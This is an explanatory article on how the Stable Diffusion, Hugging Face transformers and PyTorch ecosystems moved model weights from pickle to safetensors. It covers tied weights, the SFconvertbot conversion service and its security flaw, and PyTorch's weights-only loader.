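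Image makers also lost very little by switching. They needed the weights, all of which safetensors could hold. It could not hold some other contents of ckpt files, such as objects left over from training, but image makers had never used those. They did not need a formal security review to trust the format. The Trail of Bits review came about four months after the web UI began to support safetensors, and many hobbyists already used the format when EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced the result.

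### Pickle files that remained

The switch was most complete for the large files that people downloaded and compared. A folder listing by crj1998, a web UI user, has three checkpoints and five LoRAs, all in safetensors. A LoRA is a small file of adjustments that gives an existing model a new style or subject. The same installation still had a helper file called `model.pt` and a file of statistics ending in `.th`.

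The helper came with the program, so users had no reason to look for another version. xiele published a copy in *stable-diffusion-webui-models*, and the Hub's scanner labels it safe. It is only 214 kB and refers to three callables, all ordinary ones for rebuilding tensors. Converting it to safetensors would be easy but would bring little benefit, because an attacker who could replace a file inside the program could also change the program's code.

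Embeddings and upscalers are more of a risk because users do collect them from strangers. Old textual-inversion embeddings are often `.pt` files, and upscalers are often `.pth` files. For upscalers, the code around the file also had to change. Some programs look for an upscaler's weights in a nested dictionary named `params_ema`, but a safetensors file has only one level of names. CodeZombie kept the old code working unchanged by using a dictionary that returned itself when a program looked up `params_ema`. For LDSR, another upscaler, AUTOMATIC1111 took a more conventional route and accepted code that loaded the safetensors version directly, in *Merge pull request #5595 from wywywywy/ldsr-safetensors*.

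ComfyUI still opens files in the old formats, but it now restricts what they can do. In version 0.3.44, it added a statement to its documentation that it loads `.ckpt` files safely, and a warning for any file that it loads unsafely. By February 2026, in version 0.14.0, it had removed the unsafe loading code for PyTorch versions older than 2.4. Version 0.28.0 also dropped support for PyTorch 2.4, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI v0.28.0* (2026). Users can therefore keep their old embeddings without the old risk, as long as ComfyUI is up to date.

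These changes did not cover one part of ComfyUI. In July 2026, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-68771*, which describes a flaw in a node for loading training datasets in version 0.23.0. Without logging in, an attacker could upload a pickle file through the address meant for images, then submit a workflow that made the node open the file with `torch.load`, which ran the attacker's code. INCIBE rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on a common severity scale. Because the flaw was in loading training data, not models, a user who had downloaded only safetensors models would still have been vulnerable.

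A `.ckpt` file can cause trouble even in a program that never calls Python functions, because pickle has many kinds of instruction and the program's parser has to handle each of them correctly. The program stable-diffusion.cpp runs the model in C++ and reads `.ckpt` files with its own pickle parser. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47748* describes a flaw in this parser, which did not always check that enough of the file remained before reading on. An automated testing tool that feeds malformed files to a program made it crash in under a second. The developers fixed the flaw in a later build.

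Detection models have been the hardest to move to safetensors. ComfyUI users install add-ons that find faces or other objects in an image, and many of these add-ons depend on YOLO files in `.pt` format. *Ultralytics*, a guide to one collection of such files, mentions the usual scanner warnings about `getattr` and says weights-only loading may refuse the files. It advises users to download from a source they trust.

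ComfyUI's add-ons are Python code that runs with the user's permissions. In January 2025, ComfyUI (2025) listed two in which people had already found vulnerabilities, ComfyUI_LLMVISION and ultralytics. It announced that its add-on registry would first warn authors who used `eval` or `exec`. After one month the registry would block new uses, and after three it would block all public add-ons that used them. One reader replied that ComfyUI should ban these add-ons immediately and let their authors fix them afterwards.

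## How transformers and diffusers made safetensors the default

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for loading, training and saving language models and many other kinds of neural network. It could load safetensors files in October 2022, a month before the Stable Diffusion web UI could, but it did not save them by default until November 2023. Most web UI users loaded checkpoints that other people had made, whereas transformers users also publish models. Hugging Face waited to change the default save format because everyone who downloads those models must be able to open it.

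| Version of transformers | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.23.0 | October 2022 | Loads and saves safetensors files if the user has installed the safetensors package |
| 4.30.0 | June 2023 | Installs the package automatically, so everyone loads safetensors files where they exist |
| 4.35.0 | November 2023 | Saves PyTorch models as safetensors by default |
| 5.0.0 | January 2026 | No longer saves models as pickle files |

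### An optional format

Safetensors was an experiment at first. In the notes for one of the next releases, Hugging Face wrote only that it would "continue to explore" a format without pickle. If the safetensors package was installed, `from_pretrained`, the function most people use to load a model, looked for `model.safetensors` and fell back to the pickle file, `pytorch_model.bin`, if there was none. As EleutherAI pointed out, users probably only had to install the package. To save a model as safetensors, they had to pass `safe_serialization=True` to `save_pretrained`.

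The preference for safetensors helped only where someone had published a safetensors file. In *Convert weights to .safetensors*, Hugging Face employee julien-c proposed one for GPT-2 and merged it immediately, but left similar proposals open for review. An attacker could also leave the safetensors file out, and the library would fall back to pickle. Users could prevent this by setting `use_safetensors=True`, which rejects pickle files. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* later made the library look for a converted copy when this option is set.

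### The audit as a condition

Hugging Face wanted an outside review of safetensors before making every transformers user install it. Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, jointly hired Trail of Bits to do the review. All three clients planned to make safetensors their default format, and according to the May 2023 announcement, the results allowed them to go ahead.

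Trail of Bits found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but it did find imprecise passages in the specification and a missing check that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. Hugging Face fixed both problems and added many of the tests the reviewers proposed. The three organizations published the full report, which matters because one of them, Hugging Face, had written the library. They also acknowledged that no review can prove that software has no flaws.

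The announcement set out five steps for transformers:

1. Create the safetensors library.
2. Check that it delivers what Hugging Face promised: faster loading, loading parts of a large model, and one file for all frameworks.
3. Check that it is safe.
4. Make it a core dependency of transformers, which means that installing transformers also installs safetensors.
5. Make it the default format for saving.

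Hugging Face planned to wait a few months before the fifth step to get feedback and give enough people time to install the safetensors library, so they could open new models even with a fairly old version of transformers. Without the delay, someone who had not upgraded could have downloaded a new model with no file their software could read.

Before the audit, transformers already supported safetensors, and people who had installed the package were using it. Hugging Face waited for the audit before extending the format to people who had never chosen it.

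### Making safetensors a core dependency

The fourth step was pull request 23254, Hugging Face's *Making safetensors a core dependency*. A pull request is a proposed change that other maintainers review before it enters the code. In a short discussion, one reviewer was happy with the change but wanted other maintainers' opinions before merging it. Another replied that the project's automated tests had installed safetensors since November, and that the change might help catch more loading bugs.

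One maintainer asked whether transformers would now load safetensors but still save in the PyTorch format, and called this "a good first step". The answer was yes, with saving to follow. Reviewers asked for only one correction, which was to remove duplicate safetensors entries from `setup.py`, the file that lists what to install, and the author did so. Nobody objected to the format. By then the maintainers had tested it for about half a year, and the change left existing `.bin` files usable.

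The change reached users in version 4.30.0, and the release notes, Hugging Face's *github huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*, cite the audit. That version also let people upload models in safetensors format with `push_to_hub`, but pickle remained the default there too.

For the next five months, transformers loaded safetensors files when available but saved models as pickle files by default, which confused some users. In the forum thread *Why does Hugging Face's push_to_hub convert saved models to .bin*, a user uploaded a model saved as six safetensors files and found six `.bin` files on the Hub. Loaded tensors have no file format, and `push_to_hub` wrote them to new files in the library's default format, so a user could accidentally convert a safetensors file to pickle.

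### Saving in safetensors by default

The fifth step was pull request 27064, *Safetensors serialization by default* (Debut, 2023), which Lysandre Debut merged on 31 October 2023. Its main edit changed the default value of `safe_serialization` from false to true for PyTorch models, but the pull request changed 20 files in total, adding 433 lines and deleting 137.

Much of the extra work came from the two other frameworks that transformers supported at the time, TensorFlow and Flax. Each framework's own weights file had a distinct name, but safetensors files have the same name whichever framework wrote them. The loader therefore had to read a metadata entry in the header, with the value `pt`, `tf` or `flax`, to determine how to treat the tensors. Debut's change made the PyTorch loader convert weights marked as coming from another framework instead of stopping with an error.

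Conversion also requires translating layer names, because TensorFlow and PyTorch name the same layer differently. For encoder-decoder models, transformers had prepared this translation only when the user specified that the weights came from PyTorch. Users might no longer know the weights' origin, so Debut made the TensorFlow code prepare the translation every time and use it if the file needed it.

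The commit message also lists the addition of support for Flax. TensorFlow and Flax models were still saved in their own formats by default, and neither framework could load a safetensors checkpoint split over several files. Transformers split any model larger than 5 GB by default, so the loading limit affected most large language models. Hugging Face later removed that limit for TensorFlow in *Support sharded safetensors in TF*.

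The new default also broke some of Hugging Face's tests with DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many processors. Hugging Face fixed the tests in *Smangrul/fix failing ds ci tests*.

Users got the change in version 4.35.0, in November. Hugging Face explained in the release notes, *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, that it wanted to make users of the Hub and related libraries safer. Users could still write `.bin` files by setting `safe_serialization=False` each time they saved. The company also asked users to report two symptoms as soon as possible: an unexpected warning about missing weights, and completely wrong or random results from a model saved as safetensors and reloaded. Both symptoms can result from tied weights, the main technical obstacle to the change.

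### Tied weights and shared storage

Some models use one tensor in two places, and programmers call such weights tied. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input layer is a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token. Its output layer scores each possible next token by comparing 768 numbers produced by the network with that token's row in a table of the same shape. GPT-2 uses the same table for both layers, so its state dict has two names for one tensor, `transformer.wte.weight` and `lm_head.weight`.

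The table is large:

50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 values

38,597,376 values × 4 bytes = 154,389,504 bytes, or about 154 MB

GPT-2's weights take up about 500 MB in this number type, so writing the table twice would make the file almost a third larger.

`torch.save` avoids the second copy because it writes a shared block of memory, or storage, only once. The pickled dictionary refers to that storage under both names, so the two tensors still share memory after PyTorch loads the file.

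Safetensors cannot do this. Its header gives every tensor its own range of bytes, with no way to express that two names belong to the same numbers. Hugging Face wanted a format that several frameworks could read, and shared storage is a feature of PyTorch that not all of them have. The library that saves the model therefore has to remove the duplicate, and the library that loads it has to restore the tie:

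1. The saving library checks where each tensor's numbers are in memory and finds the names that share a storage.
2. It keeps one of these names and drops the rest.
3. It writes the remaining tensors to the file. For GPT-2, this means one table of 154 MB.
4. The loading library builds the network from its code and fills in the layer whose name is in the file.
5. It then makes the other layer use the same tensor.

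Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes `save_torch_model`, a function that saves a model and records the names of any dropped tensors in the file header's metadata, so that a reader of the file can tell a deliberate omission from a damaged file.

The fifth step works only if the model's Python code correctly declares which layers are tied. Otherwise, the output layer keeps its random initial values. GPT-2 would then process the input normally but score the next token at random. The user might see a warning about a missing `lm_head.weight`, or might notice nothing wrong until the model produced nonsense. Hugging Face asked people to report either symptom. The second is worse than a crash because the program appears to work.

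Dropping a name is safe only if the remaining tensor contains everything that the dropped one did. If two slices of an array overlap only in part, neither can replace the other. A developer can instead clone one of the tensors, which gives it its own storage. Cloning also works for tied weights, but it adds the 154 MB back and breaks the tie in memory. If someone then trains the model further without restoring the tie, the two tables will diverge.

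Hugging Face prepared for tied weights before it changed the default. Transformers 4.30.0, which made safetensors a required dependency, also added support for shared tensors and a check for tied parameters. Some users still had trouble saving models with tied weights. In *Using Trainer to save a Bartforsequenceclassification model*, a user could not save a classifier built on BART, which shares one table of token embeddings between its encoder and decoder. The only workaround the user found was to set `safe_serialization=False`, which saves the model with pickle instead.

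Memory layout causes a smaller problem of the same kind. PyTorch can swap the rows and columns of a table without moving any numbers, by changing the step sizes it uses to read them. A pickle file records these step sizes, but a safetensors header records only the shape, so the program must copy the numbers into the normal order before saving. Debut's change added this copy for two tensors in the encoder-decoder code.

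### Version 5 and the end of saving in pickle

Hugging Face (2026) released version 5.0.0 of transformers on 26 January 2026, the first major version in five years. During its preparation, a maintainer removed what the release notes call "non-safe serialization", so `save_pretrained` no longer has an option for writing a pickle file. Users can still write one by passing the model's state dict to `torch.save`. The same pull request raised the size at which transformers splits a saved model into several files from 5 GB to 50 GB.

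The removal broke programs that still passed the old option. LlamaFactory, a tool for adapting language models to new tasks, let its users export models in a "legacy format" and passed that choice to transformers as `safe_serialization`. With version 5, the export failed. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) describes a fix that passes the option only to older versions of transformers. Exports then work again, but the legacy setting has no effect with version 5.

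Some models had still needed the option during version 4. TorchAO, a PyTorch library, shrinks models by storing their weights in fewer bits and wraps the results in special tensor classes. Hugging Face's *Enable non-safetensor ser/deser for TorchAoConfig quantized model* made an exception that let users save these models without safetensors. The developers said they did not plan to support safetensors because its goals differed from those of the wrapper classes. TorchAO's tensors are Python objects with their own behavior, which a safetensors file cannot hold.

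Version 5 also ended support for TensorFlow and Flax, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*. Much of the conversion code Debut had written to make safetensors workable as the default was therefore no longer needed after little more than two years.

Hugging Face still supports loading old `.bin` files. Its *pypi transformers 5.0.0* lists dozens of discontinued features, and this is not among them. According to the *Transformers documentation*, `from_pretrained` loads safetensors files "if they're available". Otherwise it uses pickle, if the user has a recent enough version of PyTorch. That condition can be confusing. In *model weight issue*, the user krupali4655 reported that version 5 stopped at 0% without an error message while loading a vision-language model that had only `.bin` files, and blamed a security block on pickle. The diagnosis may be wrong, but the user could not switch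 to safetensors because the repository had no such files.

Keeping the pickle loader let people who depend on unconverted models continue to load them, so removing the option to save in pickle inconvenienced only those still producing new pickle files.

Tied weights still cause bugs. Version 5 of transformers rewrote the code that ties them, and the maintainers then had to correct it for BART to keep older models working. In October 2026, version 5.21.0 fixed the tying of a speech model's embeddings and of layers in several object-detection models, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Each new architecture can tie its layers in a new way, so this problem with the format recurs as long as people add models to the library.

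### Diffusers, PEFT, timm and sentence-transformers

Other libraries could reuse much of this work. Diffusers also has a `safe_serialization` option, which is now on by default. It usually saves a pipeline of several networks, each with its own weights file. The network that encodes the user's prompt is often a transformers model, so diffusers depends on transformers' saving code for that part of the pipeline.

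The diffusers maintainers faced the same question of timing in June 2024, when they planned to split large models into several files. In a discussion recorded by Hugging Face (2024), one of them suggested setting the file size limit at 10 GB and lowering it to 5 GB about three months later, to give users time to install a version that could read split models. Pedro Cuenca (pcuenca) objected to splitting by default so soon and preferred to split only official releases that required a newer diffusers anyway. Another maintainer, Wauplin, would accept a temporary limit of 50 GB, high enough that almost no model would be split. The dispute was about splitting files rather than pickle, but it followed the reasoning behind the two-stage change in transformers, that a new way of saving should wait until most people can load the result.

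PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training LoRAs and other adapters. Its files had to work with the training code in transformers, which reloads the best adapter at the end of a run. In transformers 4.30.0, Hugging Face made that code recognize adapters saved in safetensors as well as in the older pickle format. Adapters are usually small, so safetensors saves their users much less loading time than it saves people who switch between whole checkpoints.

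Hugging Face's documentation lists timm, a large collection of image models, among the projects that use safetensors. Most image classifiers have no vocabulary table to share between input and output, so timm avoids the most common form of the tied-weights problem.

Sentence-transformers, a library that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meaning, needed more work. Its models are chains of modules, and the main module is usually a transformers model, which could use that library's safetensors support. Several other modules could only save and load a file named `pytorch_model.bin`, so a single model could contain both formats. A contributor later gave all the remaining modules a `safe_serialization` option, which was on by default. One expected benefit was that LaBSE, a multilingual model, could again have a safetensors file for one of its layers.

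Sentence-transformers had to handle its LSTM module, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, differently because of shared storage. When PyTorch moves an LSTM to an NVIDIA graphics card, it packs the weights into a single block of memory for speed. The tensors in that block hold different numbers, so none of them can be dropped as duplicates. Sentence-transformers therefore moves the LSTM back to the CPU before saving it.

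Hugging Face has since added code for handling shared tensors and splitting large models to its general library for working with the Hub. It did this to encourage common conventions and so that each library doesn't need to maintain its own version. The shared save function uses safetensors unless the caller asks for pickle, so a new PyTorch library that uses it gets the safer default without writing its own code for shared tensors.

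## Hugging Face's automated conversion of old checkpoints

Hugging Face built a service to convert the pickle files already on the Hub. It makes a safetensors copy of a model's weights and offers it to the owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) dates the service's first recorded use to 7 November 2022, about six weeks after the first release of safetensors. The study also found that owners neither accepted nor refused most of the offers.

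### How the service works

The converter is a small web application on Hugging Face Spaces, a part of the site where users can host programs. A security firm described it in detail in February 2024, in HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*. A conversion had five steps:

1. Someone enters the name of a repository. Any public repository will do, and the person does not need the owner's permission.
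2. The service downloads the file `pytorch_model.bin` and loads it with PyTorch.
3. It writes the tensors to a new file, `model.safetensors`.
4. It compares the two files and stops if their sizes differ by more than 1%.
5. It opens a pull request that adds the new file to the repository. The owner can merge the pull request, close it or do nothing.

The size check would catch a conversion that lost a large layer, but it would miss wrong values because they take up as much space as correct ones. One version of Hugging Face's script also compared the warnings from the pickle and safetensors checkpoints and listed any that appeared for only one.

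Before opening a pull request, the script checked for an earlier one with the same title that was still open and based on the latest state of the repository. If the owner had changed anything since the earlier pull request, even the model's description, another conversion request could open a second one.

Until March 2023, each conversion pull request appeared under the account of the user who had requested it. Hugging Face then gave the service its own account, SFconvertbot. Owners could now see that a pull request came from Hugging Face's tool, but the standard message did not include who had requested it or why. Some requests were accidental. For example, the user ahommanCV ran the converter without realizing that it would open a pull request in someone else's repository, then apologized and closed it.

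The message attached to a typical proposal tells the owner that the new file is equivalent to the old one, cannot contain arbitrary code and loads much faster. It also says "Feel free to ignore this PR" and explains that the widgets on the model's page, where visitors can try the model, will use the new file even if the owner never merges it.

### Conversion from inside transformers

In December 2023, transformers 4.36.0 let users start a conversion without visiting the converter's page. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.36.0* describes the change as conversion "on-the-fly server-side". It applied to users who set `use_safetensors=True`, which rejects pickle files. Previously, loading with this option failed if the repository had no safetensors file.

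The new version of transformers first looked for an open pull request containing a safetensors file and, if it found one, loaded the model from there. Otherwise, it requested a conversion from the service, waited for the new pull request and loaded the file from that, according to Hugging Face's commit message. The model's owner did not have to do anything, and the user's computer never opened the pickle file.

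Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository, so loading weights from one needs safeguards. For public models, transformers accepts a pull request only from SFconvertbot. Without this check, an attacker could copy the standard title and supply altered weights. Transformers also ignores the bot's pull request if the repository has changed since it was opened, so that users do not get a converted copy of outdated weights. The first version skipped gated repositories, where users need the owner's approval to download anything.

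Hugging Face then tried to convert models for people who had not set the option. Hugging Face's *Release v4.39.0* lists "Automatic safetensors conversion when lacking these files" among the changes, but it also lists the reversal of that change. Automatic conversion without the option seems to have returned by version 4.40.0. On Hugging Face's discussion page for the converter, sukumarburra reported that models without safetensors files no longer worked offline with that version. Offline users cannot reach the conversion service, so any attempt to convert a model would fail.

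Version 5 kept the conversion code. It includes a setting to ignore conversion errors, so a failed request does not have to stop a model from loading.

### How many owners merged

Casey and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame studied the conversions in two ways. They first examined how safetensors files had got into old repositories. In August 2024 they retrieved a list of 996,939 model repositories and selected those that dated from before September 2022, had changed in 2024, and contained at least one model file. After excluding two gated repositories, they had 1,032.

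They then examined 4,889 commits that touched model files in these repositories. For each commit, they downloaded the repository as it stood at that moment and identified each model file's format from its contents rather than its extension.

Of the commits, 418 (9%) added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those merged a proposal from the conversion service. The exceptions include the three earliest, which a contributor to safetensors made to GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early language model, six days after the first release. The contributor belonged to both organizations that held the models on the Hub.

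Most of the other commits made without the service came after November 2023, when transformers began saving safetensors by default. So owners of older models seldom made a safetensors file themselves until their library did so automatically.

Of the repositories that converted by merging a proposal, 394 (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch pickle files. Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete these files because someone may still load them, and because an owner who updates only one format leaves two different models under the same name. The conversion service's pull request only adds the safetensors file and leaves the old files in place.

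The 1,032 repositories are not typical of the Hub. They make up about 0.1% of the list and exclude every model from after the release of safetensors. The requirement that a repository had changed in 2024 also biases the sample toward conversions, because merging a proposal counts as a change. A model otherwise untouched since 2021 would enter the sample only if its owner merged a conversion in 2024.

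The effect may be large. If 394 repositories are 98.7% of those that converted, about 399 converted, or 39% of the sample. The second part of the study shows that, among all repositories that received a proposal, the share that converted was less than half of that.

Much of the result also comes from a single day, 27 March 2024, when the researchers counted 131 conversions. They suggest that Hugging Face had just released a safer version of the tool, but found no concrete evidence for this. A few people with access to many repositories could have produced the same spike by merging a backlog of conversions that day.

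Casey and colleagues tracked the yearly trend by counting the formats present in each repository's last commit of each year. Use of safetensors began to rise in 2023 and kept rising in 2024. HDF5, the format associated with TensorFlow, declined, as did ONNX, apart from a brief recovery in 2022. Files written with `torch.save` were the most common every year from 2019 to 2024.

Casey and colleagues conclude that safetensors was replacing `torch.save`, but their finding about old files makes this doubtful for the repositories they studied. If almost every owner who converted kept the pickle file, safetensors files mostly added to the pickle files instead of replacing them, and the share of `torch.save` files could fall without anyone deleting one.

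The second part of the study covered the service's proposals in all repositories. The researchers combined a public log of conversions from before April 2023 with the list of pull requests on the bot's page. They report 43,596 proposals in 35,094 repositories. The total may be slightly off, since the paper gives the same number for the links collected from the bot's page alone.

Of these proposals, 83.5% were still open and 13.9% had been merged, which leaves about 2.6% that someone had closed. The rate per repository was a little better, because some repositories had several proposals and an owner needs only one:

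43,596 × 13.9% ≈ 6,060 merged proposals

6,060 ÷ 35,094 ≈ 17% of repositories, if no repository merged more than one

The share of merged proposals rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, even though owners had had less time to respond to the later ones. By 2024 transformers was saving safetensors by default, so more owners would have known the format. People may also have become more selective about which models they submitted. The study does not separate these explanations.

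Outcomes differed most between Hugging Face's staff and everyone else. Staff proposals were merged 93% of the time, while 84.3% of other people's proposals stayed open. Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that employees trust the tool and that other developers either do not trust or do not want it.

Access probably explains much of the gap. Employees could often merge a proposal themselves or ask a colleague to do it, while an outsider who submitted a student's abandoned model for conversion had nobody to ask. For example, Patry proposed a safetensors file for GPT-2 Large on 19 February 2023, and another maintainer, sgugger, merged it three days later.

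### Why proposals stayed open

Few owners gave a reason. Among tens of thousands of proposals, Casey and colleagues found only 27 with at least two comments from people. Owners who commented had noticed the proposal and cared enough to reply, so their concerns may differ from those of the majority who didn't comment.

The main concern in these discussions was whether the new file worked. The owner of one model thanked seiing for a proposal and asked whether anyone had checked that the weights gave the same results. Nobody answered, and the proposal stayed open. The question was sensible, because a person cannot compare two files of several gigabytes by reading them, and the person who clicked the button may never have run the model.

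Some conversions failed. After Jartemio merged a proposal from WhiteZero, a user reported that the file was corrupted and would not load. Casey and colleagues found owners who described crashes, missing files and worse performance. In one case, the new file produced the output of the base model, without the owner's refinements. On the converter's discussion page, users reported a missing weight and a Llama 2 model whose output changed after conversion.

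Casey and colleagues worry that safetensors itself may damage weights. That seems unlikely, because the format stores the same numbers that were in memory. If a converted model breaks, the converter more plausibly mishandled tied weights or left out a tensor. Whatever the cause, the owner has a broken model, so it was reasonable to test a converted file before merging it.

Hugging Face's developers discussed automating such tests in one of the 27 pull requests. They confirmed that the tool already did some checking of inference, or running a trained model. It did not check hidden states, the numbers passed between a network's layers. Two versions of a model could therefore pass the test with different hidden states, which would affect people who use those states.

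Other owners did not know what safetensors was or who was offering it. The user notSoNLPnerd merged the bot's proposal after confirming that it was "a legit upgrade from HF folks". One developer criticized the tool and questioned the point of the format. Hugging Face staff replied by describing what an attacker could do with write access to a company's model files.

A few proposals could not be merged as they stood. One from the bot conflicted with changes to `config.json`, the file that describes a model's architecture. The owner could ignore the proposal, according to the message, but would have had to resolve the conflict by hand to merge it.

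In the same study, Casey and colleagues read 418 posts, pull requests and discussions about safetensors on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, which happens to equal the number of commits. Many people wanted to know how to load the files. Others had trouble installing the library, converting files or merging several into one. Two researchers sorted the posts independently and agreed closely. People mostly write to such forums when something goes wrong, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problems were.

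A pull request would stay open whether the owner doubted the file or never opened the notification, so the open pull requests don't show that most owners distrusted the service. Many had probably stopped looking at their repositories.

### The converter's own exposure to pickle

The service had to load a pickle file to convert it, and until 2024 it used PyTorch's unrestricted loader. Anyone could choose which file it converted, so the service was loading strangers' pickle files, which Hugging Face was advising its users not to do.

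Trail of Bits (2023) had already found, in its March review of safetensors, that the PyTorch conversion utility was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. When people ran the script from the command line on their own computers, it displayed a warning that they had to dismiss before it would continue. The hosted service ran the same code in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the system.

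On 21 February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could have given an attacker control of the SFconvertbot account. The conversion service ran in a container that protected Hugging Face's other systems reasonably well, but the container also held the service's own credentials. With these, an attacker could have sent pull requests to any repository on the Hub under a name that owners associated with Hugging Face.

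The service also kept running between requests, so an attacker who got in could have stayed and altered other people's models as they were converted. Users converting a private repository had to supply an access token, which works like a password, and an attacker could have collected these tokens too.

HiddenLayer stopped once it had confirmed the problem, without taking the bot's credentials or tampering with anyone's model, and it told Hugging Face before publishing. It raised the possibility that someone else had already exploited the weakness. A safetensors file cannot run code, so the most likely harm from a tampered conversion was a model with altered behavior, such as a face recognition system that let a particular person through. Such a change is very hard to find by examining the weights.

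The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft were among the organizations that had merged its pull requests. HiddenLayer checked the ten most downloaded models from each of the two companies and found that those that had merged a pull request from the bot had more than 16 million downloads in a month. The owner of one popular Google repository had only ever accepted one pull request, which came from the bot. HiddenLayer had not detected any tampering with that model.

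The merge rates found by Casey and colleagues show that most owners on the Hub accepted none of the bot's changes, contrary to HiddenLayer's statement that owners widely accepted them without dispute. HiddenLayer's description may have been true of the largest repositories, which matter more because so many people download from them. Even there, the person who merged was not always from the company that owned the repository. In a Microsoft repository, for example, the bot's proposal was merged by nielsr, a Hugging Face employee.

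From version 4.36.0, transformers could load weights straight from the bot's open proposals, even if the repository's owner never merged them. The library checked each proposal's author, which kept out impostors but would not have stopped someone who controlled the bot's real account. In the weeks before HiddenLayer's report, tampered weights could therefore have reached users who had set `use_safetensors=True`, the ones who had taken the most care to avoid pickle.

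Neither HiddenLayer nor Casey and colleagues describe what Hugging Face changed afterwards. The best public evidence is an error message that darthhexx reported on the converter's discussion page later in 2024, after a conversion failed with "Unsupported class torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v3". This is one of PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding tensors, and an unrestricted loader would have called it. The service had apparently begun to check callables against an allowlist, as weights-only loading does. That would fix the vulnerability HiddenLayer found, but it would also block some harmless models.

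Hugging Face continued to maintain the script. In September 2025, Cyrilvallez (2025) copied an updated version from the Space to the safetensors project on GitHub, after just learning that a second copy existed there. For a time, people who ran the GitHub copy on their own machines had an older version than the one on the Space. Cyrilvallez and Patry agreed that the script did not belong in any library.

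### Whether an unmerged proposal is a failure

The safetensors file is available on the Hub as soon as the bot opens the pull request, so a low merge rate isn't clearly a failure. Even if the owner never accepts the file, Transformers can find it, the widgets can run it, and users can download it by giving the pull request's number. Hugging Face designed the system this way and told owners that they could ignore the pull requests.

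Loading converted weights without waiting for a merge particularly helps users of abandoned models, whose owners will never merge the conversion. Conversion can also make a malicious repository safer to use because it doesn't copy any code from the pickle file, although the weights may still be harmful.

Until the owner merges the conversion, it mainly benefits people who ask for it. Someone who calls `from_pretrained` without setting `use_safetensors=True` can still end up with the pickle file if the main version of the repository has nothing else. Programs other than transformers usually look only at the main version. After the merge, everyone with a reasonably recent version of transformers gets the safetensors file without changing a setting, which matters because most users never change the settings.

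An unmerged file is also less dependable. It becomes outdated as soon as the owner changes the repository, and transformers then has to request another conversion. If the owner closes the pull request, the library no longer finds the file. Nobody who knows the model has vouched for it, so the user relies on the bot and its automatic checks, and the HiddenLayer report shows how much then depends on the bot's account.

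The service also never handled every kind of pickle file. In early 2024 it required a file named `pytorch_model.bin`, the name that transformers used. Detection models in `.pt` files and checkpoints that stored a whole Python object did not qualify, so the service proposed no conversion for them.

The profile page for Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot* account later showed a figure of 51,307, apparently its total activity. By that measure, the service produced safe copies of a great many models with almost no effort from their owners. It did much less to change what people download by default.

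## PyTorch's switch to weights-only loading

Hugging Face could convert a pickle file, but the original usually stayed on the Hub, where anyone could still download and open it. In version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's developers made weights-only loading the default for `torch.load`, the function that opens PyTorch checkpoints. The function still reads pickle files, but by default it refuses any callable that is not on an allowlist. The change required nothing from model owners and covered files that nobody had scanned or converted. However, it also stopped some harmless files from loading, and two serious flaws in the restricted loader later became public.

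### How the restricted unpickler works

Python's own unpickler imports whatever a file refers to. PyTorch's developers wrote a second version of the pickle machine that never imports anything at a file's request. According to the version 2.6 source code in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, this machine handles 34 kinds of instruction and stops with an error at any other. A comment in the code labels four of them "risky", and each has its own check:

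- **GLOBAL** fetches a callable by name. The machine looks the name up in a table of callables that PyTorch or the user's program has already imported, and stops if it isn't there.
- **REDUCE** calls a function. The machine first checks again that the function is on the allowlist.
- **NEWOBJ** creates an object of a given class, which must be on the allowlist.
- **BUILD** fills an object with its saved contents. The machine does this only for tensors, parameters (the tensors that training adjusts), ordered dictionaries and allowlisted classes.

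Hugging Face's doctored example file, which holds a sentence of text and a reference to `exec`, would fail at the first check. The machine would not find `exec` in its table and would stop before reaching the instruction to call it. The Llama file would load as before, because `OrderedDict`, `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and the storage types are all in the table.

The second check, on REDUCE, is needed because a permitted function can return one that isn't permitted. For example, if a user added `getattr` to the allowlist to open a YOLO file, a file could use it to fetch another function, but the machine would not call that function unless it was also on the list.

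The default allowlist contains little beyond what a state dict needs. It has 11 general entries, including `OrderedDict`, the basic tensor class, and Python's sets and complex numbers. It also includes PyTorch's number types, its tensor and storage classes, some entries for models that store weights in fewer bits, and 12 functions for rebuilding different kinds of tensor. The developers have to extend the list as PyTorch changes. It now includes `_rebuild_tensor_v3`, which Hugging Face's conversion service rejected in 2024.

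NumPy's functions are not on the list. The developers explain in a comment that they do not control those functions, whereas they wrote the tensor-rebuilding functions themselves. Excluding NumPy's functions is sensible for security but inconvenient, because many training scripts save results calculated with NumPy alongside the weights.

Users can add their own callables, except from four modules that PyTorch always blocks: `sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`. Python's operating-system functions are in `posix` on Linux and macOS and in `nt` on Windows. Other Python modules can start programs, and PyTorch lets users decide whether to allow callables from them.

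### Ways around a refusal

When the weights-only unpickler blocks a callable, the error message gives the callable's full name and two possible remedies. The user can reload the file with `weights_only=False`, which the message says "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, or add the callable to the allowlist. The message tells users to do either only if they trust the source of the file.

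PyTorch documents five settings that change what `torch.load` accepts:

| Setting | Where it applies | What a file can use |
|---|---|---|
| `add_safe_globals([...])` | The rest of the program's run, unless the program clears the list | The default allowlist and the added callables |
| `safe_globals([...])` | One block of code | The default allowlist and the added callables |
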